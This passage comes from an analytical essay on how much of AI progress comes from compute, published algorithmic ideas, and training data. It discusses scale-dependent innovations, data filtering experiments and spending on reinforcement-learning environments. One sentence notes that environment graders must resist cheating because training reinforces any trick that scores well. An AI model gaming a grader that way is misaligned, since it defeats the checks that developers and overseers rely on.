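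Whitfill showed how large the error could be by considering only data, not parameters. The estimated rate of software progress is the rate at which loss falls each year with the amount of data held constant, divided by β, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls as data increases. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, the Chinchilla value, whereas the 2024 paper estimated it at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the yearly fall in loss stays the same, the paper overstated the growth rate about ninefold.

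The ninefold correction divides the logarithm of annual growth by nine. If this applied to all software progress, a gain of 2.8× a year would become about 1.12×, and software's share would fall from about 39 percent to 7 percent. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its sample. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could appear as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on whether better algorithms coincided with more data or less.

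Ho accepted the point about his paper and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The Rosetta Stone method avoids part of the problem by measuring k within families that share a recipe, which is closer to an experiment. Whitfill would prefer a real experiment, in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, they would need an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their algorithms.

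Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. The 2024 paper excludes it. Later estimates include some of its benefits, because benchmark scores reflect them, but public data on post-training compute is too sparse to show a trend. Ho's review lists an informal figure from Anthropic of 3× a year and a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Multiplying Anthropic's figure by the 3× for pretraining gives 9×, close to Ho's best guess, but Anthropic's figure came with no reasoning or published support. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, so a comparison of training compute alone counts gains from that extra compute as software progress.

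### Whether the software was published

Premise 1 could be true even if software's share were 71 percent, because that share includes data and in-house engineering as well as published ideas. All three move the line left in the same way, so the standard method can't separate their effects.

The 2024 paper estimated the contribution of one published idea, the transformer, putting its compute-efficiency gain at 9.6× (90 percent interval 4.3× to 34.5×). On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23 percent of the software gain the paper calculated for 2014 to 2023. The other 77 percent can't be divided among specific ideas, because the equation is too coarse to measure most individual innovations. The paper's data came from around 200 papers, so developers had described many of the models publicly, but a paper can report a model's size and test results with little detail on how its developer prepared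 the training data.

How much secrecy would slow progress depends heavily on the fraction of software gains that comes from published papers. Suppose software improves 10× a year, compute grows 5×, and half of the software gain, measured in logarithms, reaches a developer through new papers. If the papers stopped and nothing replaced them, software would improve about 3.2× a year and effective compute would grow about 16× instead of 50×. Its logarithmic growth rate would fall by 29 percent. If papers supplied only a tenth of the software gain, the growth rate would fall by 6 percent. Both cases fit the same data on compute, capability and dates, so choosing between them requires evidence about where developers got particular improvements.

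## Ideas whose benefit grows with compute

Outsiders rarely know where a company found a particular improvement, but they can test the improvements that are public. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and revised a year later. They rebuilt older and newer language models at small scale and measured how much compute each well-known idea saves. They wanted to explain the 22,000× software gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for roughly the decade up to 2023.

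Most of the ideas saved little compute. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which saved more as models grew. Improvements like this, whose compute-efficiency gains grow with training compute, are called scale-dependent innovations.

### Testing ideas one at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

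| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-RMSNorm | Post-RMSNorm | Keeps the signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.87× |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how each training step adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms the signals within each layer | 1.17× |
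| Cosine decay | Inverse square-root decay | Shrinks the training steps over time | Under 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33×. When they included the switch from the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A company that tests its improvements separately and multiplies the results could overstate its progress.

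Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so the team took estimates from other papers. These put the gain at up to 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token), about 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to just under 10×. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes thinks the tokeniser figure is too high because it compares good practice with the odd choice of using an English-only tokeniser on multilingual text. Even with that figure included, all the improvements together come to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

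### A steeper curve

The missing gain could come from ideas that help large models more than small ones. To look for such ideas, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in eight sizes and compared how quickly their losses fell as compute increased. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.28× as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reached with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26× as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

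We can estimate the compute at the second point from the transformer's own scaling curve. The researchers treat 1.9 as the loss that no model can get below, so the transformer had to cut the rest of its loss from 3.4 to 2.5. That part falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.094, so the cut takes 25 to 30 times as much compute, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain therefore grew roughly fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold, which gives an exponent of

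log(26/6.28) / log(30) ≈ 0.42.

If the same relationship continued, the transformer's gain at training compute C would be

gain ≈ 6.28 × (C / 10^15)^0.42.

At 10^23 FLOP that is about 14,000×.

This exponent also implies how much more the transformer benefits from extra compute. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^−p for the transformer and C^−q for the LSTM. To match the transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so the gain grows as C^(p/q − 1). Since p is 0.094 and the gain's exponent is 0.42, q is about 0.066. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of the remaining loss in a transformer and about 14 percent in an LSTM. This difference compounds with each further tenfold increase.

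None of the other changes the researchers tested at several scales behaved like this. The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same slope, and so did transformers trained with Adam (a close relative of AdamW) and with SGD.

### How far the slope can be trusted

The extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP goes far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP is 500,000 times larger. The two measurements behind the exponent span only one and a half orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends that range by another six and a half.

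Small changes in the measurements therefore change the extrapolated gain a lot. The revised paper puts the two measured gains at 7.9× and 29×. If the compute at each point is unchanged, the exponent falls to 0.38 and the gain at 10^23 FLOP falls to about 9,000×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the original gains as about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 28× at 10^17. Extending a line through those points to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of just under 3,000×.

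Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to many training runs instead of drawing a line through two points, and their own estimates are lower. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they now put the gain from switching to the transformer at 352×. They separately count a later correction to how developers scaled transformers, which multiplies the gain by another 3.7, for a total of about 1,300×. The line through the revised measurements gives about 4,000× at the same compute. The exact factor is very uncertain, but the transformer's advantage clearly grew with compute at the scales they tested.

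The LSTMs may have been badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or even change the slope. Better tuning has changed a similar comparison before. Researchers long thought SGD was far worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

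### The Chinchilla correction

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law and concluded that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing model size and training data in equal proportion.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on nearly five times as many tokens.

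| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The penalties come from the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants. Gopher's larger size lowered its predicted loss relative to Chinchilla's, but its shortage of data raised it by more. A developer who kept Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters and scaled up both until the predicted loss matched Chinchilla's would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what Chinchilla used.

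A developer who kept Gopher's ratio of training tokens to parameters at every scale would waste about half its compute. The Kaplan rule was worse because its ratio moved further from the best one as compute increased, so the benefit of correcting it grew with scale. According to Forethought, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules are about equally efficient at 10^20 FLOP but differ by about 10× or more at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the formulas rather than from new training runs, so their figure depends on the Chinchilla law being right.

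Byrnes suggests that the error lasted so long because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The mistaken rule was also a published idea, which complicates the case for publishing.

### What the total comes to

The 2026 conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives the original total, 6,930×. The November 2026 revision cuts that total by about half, entirely because it lowers its estimate for the transformer.

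| Source of the gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Scale-independent ideas | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total, before rounding | 6,930× | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the revised total accounts for 81 percent of the 22,000×, and the two scale-dependent ideas make up 88 percent of that total. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 9.6×, but their equation used the same value at every scale.

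The totals are for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers took as the 2023 frontier, based on the trend among notable models. Chinchilla had used 45 times that much a year earlier. The same method would give a larger gain at the compute of the largest models, so the close match with 22,000× partly results from choosing this budget.

A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. In the first version of the study, where the gap was smaller, the researchers suggested that data selection, better tokenisers or many small innovations might explain it. They did not test the effect of training data, but Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* and attributed a 12.0× gain to data and 3.7× to models between 2019 and 2025, at 10^19 FLOP. Unpublished techniques could also explain some of the gap, but the researchers could not detect them because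 outsiders can only test ideas that someone has described.

### Compute or ideas

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. One is that growth in compute produced most of the "algorithmic" progress. Byrnes imagines a world in which developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then only make their models larger. If the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, Ho and colleagues' method would record a further 10× of software progress between those years, even though nobody had improved the software.

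Forethought quantified this using the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400× as compute grew. It would have risen 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. On a log scale, holding compute fixed removes about half of the measured gain, and the switch to the transformer accounts for nearly all the rest.

The other conclusion is that two openly published ideas made the compute worth buying. By the revised figures, an LSTM developer using 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would get roughly the same result as a transformer developer using 10^19 FLOP. At that ratio, if a result cost $1 million with a well-scaled transformer, it would cost about $1.3 billion with an LSTM. Few investors would have paid for today's data centres on those terms. The transformer therefore caused some of the growth in compute, although every accounting method in the literature records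 that growth as compute.

Both arguments describe the same gain, and no calculation can divide it between them. Suppose an idea gives a 10× gain at 10^18 FLOP and a 100× gain at 10^21 FLOP. If a developer goes from the old technique at 10^18 FLOP to the new one at 10^21 FLOP, effective compute rises 100,000×.

| Order of the changes | Credited to the idea | Credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the idea, then scale up | 10× (20%) | 10,000× (80%) |
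| Scale up, then adopt the idea | 100× (40%) | 1,000× (60%) |

The developer ends up with the same model whether the idea or the extra compute comes first. One of the five orders of magnitude exists only because the two are combined, and whichever is added second gets the credit for it. Shapley values average over both sequences and give the idea 30 percent, but that is a rule for sharing credit, not a measurement. Removing each input in turn doesn't settle the split either, because it counts the shared order of magnitude twice. The developer loses two orders of magnitude without the idea and four without the extra compute, so the losses add up to 120 percent of the total gain.

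The previous section's logarithmic shares avoid this problem only if a gain is the same at every scale. Even then, they describe only growth between two dates. If capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, there would be none if either were zero, so the total can't be divided into a share for each.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that use the same algorithms and more compute each year. These models become 63 percent more efficient a year relative to LSTMs, but they stay exactly 2× as efficient as ordinary transformers, so progress measured against transformers is zero. The choice of reference also affects comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has ten times another's compute and both use the transformer. With an exponent of 0.42, the first company's lead in effective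 compute is about 26-fold measured against the LSTM, but tenfold measured against the transformer.

Comparison with current models is more useful for the secrecy dispute. As long as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps widening, companies benefit without reading any new papers. If most past software progress was of this kind, an end to publication would slow future progress less than historical rates suggest. That supports premise 1, but only until someone finds another idea of the same importance.

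### Ideas that let developers use their compute

The argument that ideas make compute usable applies to ideas that steepen scaling curves and also to ideas that let models run well on thousands of chips. A design can be efficient on paper and still run poorly at that scale. On this view, much of architecture research aims to remove obstacles to scaling up.

Byrnes gives the example of techniques that let transformers handle longer texts. The original transformer could in principle take in text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it would need so much memory that the chips would do almost no useful arithmetic. In 2019, multi-query attention made longer texts practical by reducing the memory required, but lowered quality somewhat. Later variants, including DeepSeek's MLA, recovered most of the lost quality and kept the memory savings. Byrnes thinks these techniques were probably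 very important but says he doesn't know how to quantify them.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also gives multi-query attention as an example of an innovation that depends on compute. The technique does very little for small models, which have memory to spare, but became crucial as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a stable size, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps large ones.

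Counting FLOP misses a lot of this work. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's main operation on a chip, leaves the number of operations unchanged but made some training runs three times as fast, according to Byrnes. Methods for splitting a model across many chips may not change the number of operations either, but the largest runs would be impossible without them.

Byrnes also explains how estimates of progress can miss such work. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilization falls to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, which makes the new cluster 1.5× as productive. An outsider sees more computing power at the same 60 percent utilization and attributes the whole gain to compute. If the company reports the 1.5× as algorithmic progress,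 anyone who multiplies it by the company's growth in compute counts the same gain twice.

Byrnes suspects that this double counting explains some of Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to more than 16,000×, though commenters told Byrnes that Amodei may have meant only the recent rate. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. He admits that he has no experience training language models, and he had put the total at 3× to 5× in an earlier draft.

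As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), better use of the chips (2.5×) and better data (8×), which multiply to 600. He chose most of these factors to fit the total, so they show little more than that his account is possible.

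This argument supports the role of publication less strongly than it first appears to. Multi-query attention and FlashAttention are published ideas, but keeping a particular cluster busy is mostly engineering, which has to be redone whenever the company changes its chips or the size of its models. Engineers can learn the principle from a paper, but they still have to make it work on their own machines.

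### What a company measures from month to month

The decade-long estimates use the LSTM as their reference, so they are especially vulnerable to scale-dependence. Companies that report efficiency gains of several times a year may be measuring something else. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) works through how companies probably measure these gains. His topic is whether AI systems that automate AI research could cause explosive progress on a fixed stock of computers, which depends partly on how much algorithms improve when compute doesn't grow.

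In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. Part of this gain may exist only because the new algorithms ran on three times the compute. To remove that part, the company should run the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

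The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models. A study that compares today's models with LSTMs includes all the growth in compute since 2017. A company that compares its new algorithms with last year's leaves out the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, because its baseline is always recent.

More frequent measurement makes the distortion smaller still. If a new idea's gain grows as steeply with compute as the transformer's, with an exponent of 0.42, and a company's training compute grows 5× a year, then compute growth inflates the gain by about 2× when the company measures it a year after discovery, and by about 1.2× when it measures after three months. The inflation would be smaller for most ideas, because their gains grow less steeply than the transformer's.

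Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. If he is right, a large yearly gain reported by a company mostly reflects real improvement over its last recipe, and new ideas and better data matter more to current growth than the history of the LSTM suggests. Even then, the improvements may not have come from papers.

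Others worry more about how few large ideas there have been than about the measurements. In the comments on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one reader concludes from the linked paper that progress on software alone would be slow. Another replies that if two changes produced 91 percent of the progress from 2017 to 2025, as the paper's first version found, nobody can know what a third would do. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such ideas arrive.

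### Who can find the next one

Mixture-of-experts may be a third idea whose benefit grows with compute. Forethought cites two later papers in which its advantage over ordinary transformers increases with scale. One estimates a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP, both above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. The benefit of reinforcement learning for reasoning may also depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Other ideas may become less useful as compute grows. One paper that Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps at small scale but does harm once there is enough compute.

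An idea whose benefit grows with compute is hard to recognise in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the next such idea might even make small models worse, in which case a university group could test it, see no benefit and give up. Developers with the most compute are best placed to find these ideas, and they also gain the most from them once published. A student and Google could both read the transformer paper, but the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of hundreds at frontier scale.

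Large amounts of compute also make these ideas harder to keep secret. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might be 100× as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000×, and a researcher who tried it at scale would find the difference hard to miss. If a leading company hid an idea like that today, competitors with similar compute would have a good chance of finding it themselves. Someone would still have to think of trying it, though, and researchers without that compute might see too little benefit to pursue it.

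## Training data as a driver

Gundlach and colleagues tested model designs themselves but took their figure for better datasets, a gain of about 3×, from other papers. "Better data" is hard to test because it covers several kinds of work, including some that researchers describe in papers and some that companies pay for and never discuss.

### What better data means

Most pretraining text starts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer can scrape more of the web, extract each page's readable text more cleanly, and delete duplicates. The developer then filters out pages that look useless, using simple rules or a classifier (a small model that scores each document for quality). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text some published filters keep.

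| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

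The developer also chooses the mixture, meaning how much code, mathematics, scientific writing and ordinary web text the model sees.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. Distillation also uses one model to train another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from BERT, an early Google language model, and kept 97 percent of its capability with 3 percent of the training compute. This 33-fold efficiency gain is available only to someone who already has BERT, since training both models took 103 percent of BERT's compute. Distillation also does little to advance the frontier, because the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

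In post-training, better data increasingly means better reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Many companies buy these environments from specialist vendors.

### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that varied data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of text that a classifier picked from scrapes of the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

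They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They also measured how performance rose with compute at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each one. Loss would have been a misleading measure because the training text changed from run to run, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

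At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 improved compute efficiency by 12.0×, and the change in model recipe improved it by 3.7×. Data accounts for 66 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The two gains also looked largely independent, since the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88 percent of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations.

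If the gains were also fully independent in compute terms, they would multiply to about 44×. Patel and Han's figure for both changes together is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Score gains can add up without the compute savings multiplying, because the savings also depend on how steeply scores rise with compute. This overlap makes data's share uncertain. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, data gets more than half the credit in either order, with 92 percent if we change it first but only 52 percent if we change it second.

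The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a later and larger corpus than OpenWebText, did much worse in the experiment. It includes medical papers, computer code and patents, which may do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the corpora differently. Patel and Han also think the uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars show, because they could tune only a few settings and had to extrapolate some of the results for The Pile and for one of the recipes.

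Even the combined gain of 1.57× a year is well below the estimates for all software progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is 41 percent of a 3× annual gain and 20 percent of Ho's best guess of 10×. The experiment left out tokenisers, synthetic data, expert-written data and post-training. The gain it measured from model research also includes little of what Patel and Han consider that research's main contribution, which is making larger amounts of compute usable.

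### Whether the gain survives at scale

The largest runs in the experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP model, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A large model can absorb a lot of junk along with the useful text, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so frontier developers, who train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, would have to repeat it.

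Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, a model trained on the full sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with models trained on most of the filtered versions, but at 330 million parameters or more, training on the full sample beat all five after enough passes through the data. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about Paris still contains the word "France".

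Filtering should still help at today's frontier. The researchers extrapolate that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat RefinedWeb only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of current frontier pretraining compute. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will reach that level in nearly five years. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample held 10 billion tokens.

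Until then, the best policy is probably a looser filter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training on unfiltered text beat repeating a strictly filtered set, but that an intermediate filter would probably beat both. It also found that mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, overfit more to repeated text and lose their advantage over ordinary models as repetition increases, so their developers have a particular need for more distinct text. A paper can give developers a complete description of a filter, but they have to get the text elsewhere.

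Patel and Han's large data gain may be compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who explained most of the 22,000× software gain with only a small allowance for data. The forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data and not algorithms* suggests that this is because the 22,000× figure is based on how well models predict text, while better data may mainly improve how well they do tasks. If so, some of the gain from data comes on top of the 22,000×.

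### Millidge's case

Beren Millidge made the argument for data a year before the experiment, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He objected that forecasters split progress into compute and "algorithms", and so wrongly count improvements in data as algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3. By his account, its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and better matched to the skills developers care about.

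He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, like a child prepared from birth for one exam. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, which Llama 2 may well recall better than Qwen3.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument. If developers choose data to suit the benchmarks, some of the measured progress is specific to those benchmarks. Millidge partly concedes this, saying that, on a cynical view, "high quality" data means data that matches the evaluations. He still thinks the gains are worthwhile, since people want most of the skills involved.

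Millidge acknowledged that his case was "theoretically just vibes" because it rested on experience in the field. He proposed training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment, and the result was the one he said he would bet on. But they used public corpora instead of the Qwen3 training set, which Millidge had suggested as the modern data, so his strongest example remains untested.

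In his review for Epoch AI, Ho found the argument partly persuasive and considered synthetic data and distillation the strongest evidence for it. He also thought data explained why capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent ideas could not explain.

He doubts that distillation and synthetic data account for most of the progress in software, because excluding them should then have slowed the measured rate. Some studies tried to exclude them and still found extremely fast progress. His own 2024 study attributed most of the efficiency gain to data, but that result is inconclusive because the intervals were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

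### Data that companies buy

None of this covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores don't separate the effect of new training tasks from that of better algorithms or more reinforcement learning.

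Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI companies to find out what developers buy. One product is a copy of a website such as Airbnb, with tasks like finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates. Another is a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests to see whether the model has fixed it. The grader has to be hard to cheat, because training will reinforce any trick that scores well. The tasks also have to be difficult but possible, since a model that always fails or always succeeds learns nothing.

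Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. One vendor estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so the task makes up 8 to 45 percent of the combined cost. Prices in China look similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behavior in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

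Total spending on environments is much less certain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing, estimates tens of millions of dollars a year across vendors of coding and computer-use environments. The two figures cover different things and may come from different dates, but the difference is still large.

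Vendors' revenue is firmer evidence. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to those professionals, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor was claiming $2 billion in annual recurring revenue by July. Deeptune, the company it acquired, builds reinforcement-learning environments.

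These sums are large, but small beside spending on compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending grew fourfold over the preceding year, Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the year that its $1 billion environment budget was meant to cover, so the environment budget equaled about 5 percent of compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of that compute serves customers, so the comparison understates the importance of data in training. Spending less on data also doesn't mean that data contributes little, since compute for reinforcement learning is wasted without good tasks.

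### Published methods and private datasets

Premise 1 lists data among the inputs that secrecy leaves intact. This is clearly right for a dataset. A company that has paid for 10,000 expert-written tasks keeps them when its competitors stop publishing, and no paper would have contained them.

Everything in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so the 12.0× gain measures what open work on methods for making datasets achieved. It is the best-measured gain from data in the literature. It seems to favour the other side of the dispute, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain was new to the frontier companies, which may already have had better corpora of their own.

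Unpublished data methods are probably easier to rediscover than an unpublished architecture like the transformer would be. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the data, training a model and checking whether it does better. A training run of 10^19 FLOP takes one modern AI chip less than a day, although a data filter that improves models at that scale may not improve frontier models. Developers already test the data they buy in this way. Huxiu reports that Chinese companies now run ablations on purchased data and blacklist vendors whose data proves to be bad.

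Overall, the evidence on training data supports premise 1, more through post-training than through pretraining. Pretraining data draws heavily on published filters and corpora. Companies mostly buy the data behind recent post-training gains or build it privately, so a halt in publishing would hardly affect it. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much capability this data adds, so the support for premise 1 is based on where the data comes from and what companies pay for it.

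A company can keep its training data out of its papers, however, and still find that a competitor has bought much the same data from the same vendor. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an environment costs four to five times as much if the vendor agrees to sell it to only one customer, which gives developers a strong reason to accept sharing. Some developers build environments in-house instead, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), advertises that developers of open models are now adopting what the company built for frontier laboratories. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also plans an Asian office to win more customers there, including Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese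 AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories already spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

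## Shared progress and company-specific advantage

One form of shared progress occurs when several developers buy the same training tasks and all become more efficient at about the same time, even if none of them publishes anything. A developer has a company-specific advantage when it is more efficient than the others at the same date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure both and compare them with the effect of compute. They found that scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

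### One equation for 809 models

The researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took most of the scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard and used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. They calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

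Here y is the model's score and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, about 1 for 73 percent and about 2 for 88 percent. β is the rise in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures shared progress. ν is the same for every model from one developer, so it captures company-specific advantage, or "secret sauce". ε is the part of an individual model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

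The three periods each last nine months to a year. The equation measures δ relative to the first period and ν relative to small developers not on a list of ten major ones.

Both terms are in log-odds, and a conversion turns them into compute. If δ raises the log-odds by some amount, a developer could have got the same rise by multiplying compute by

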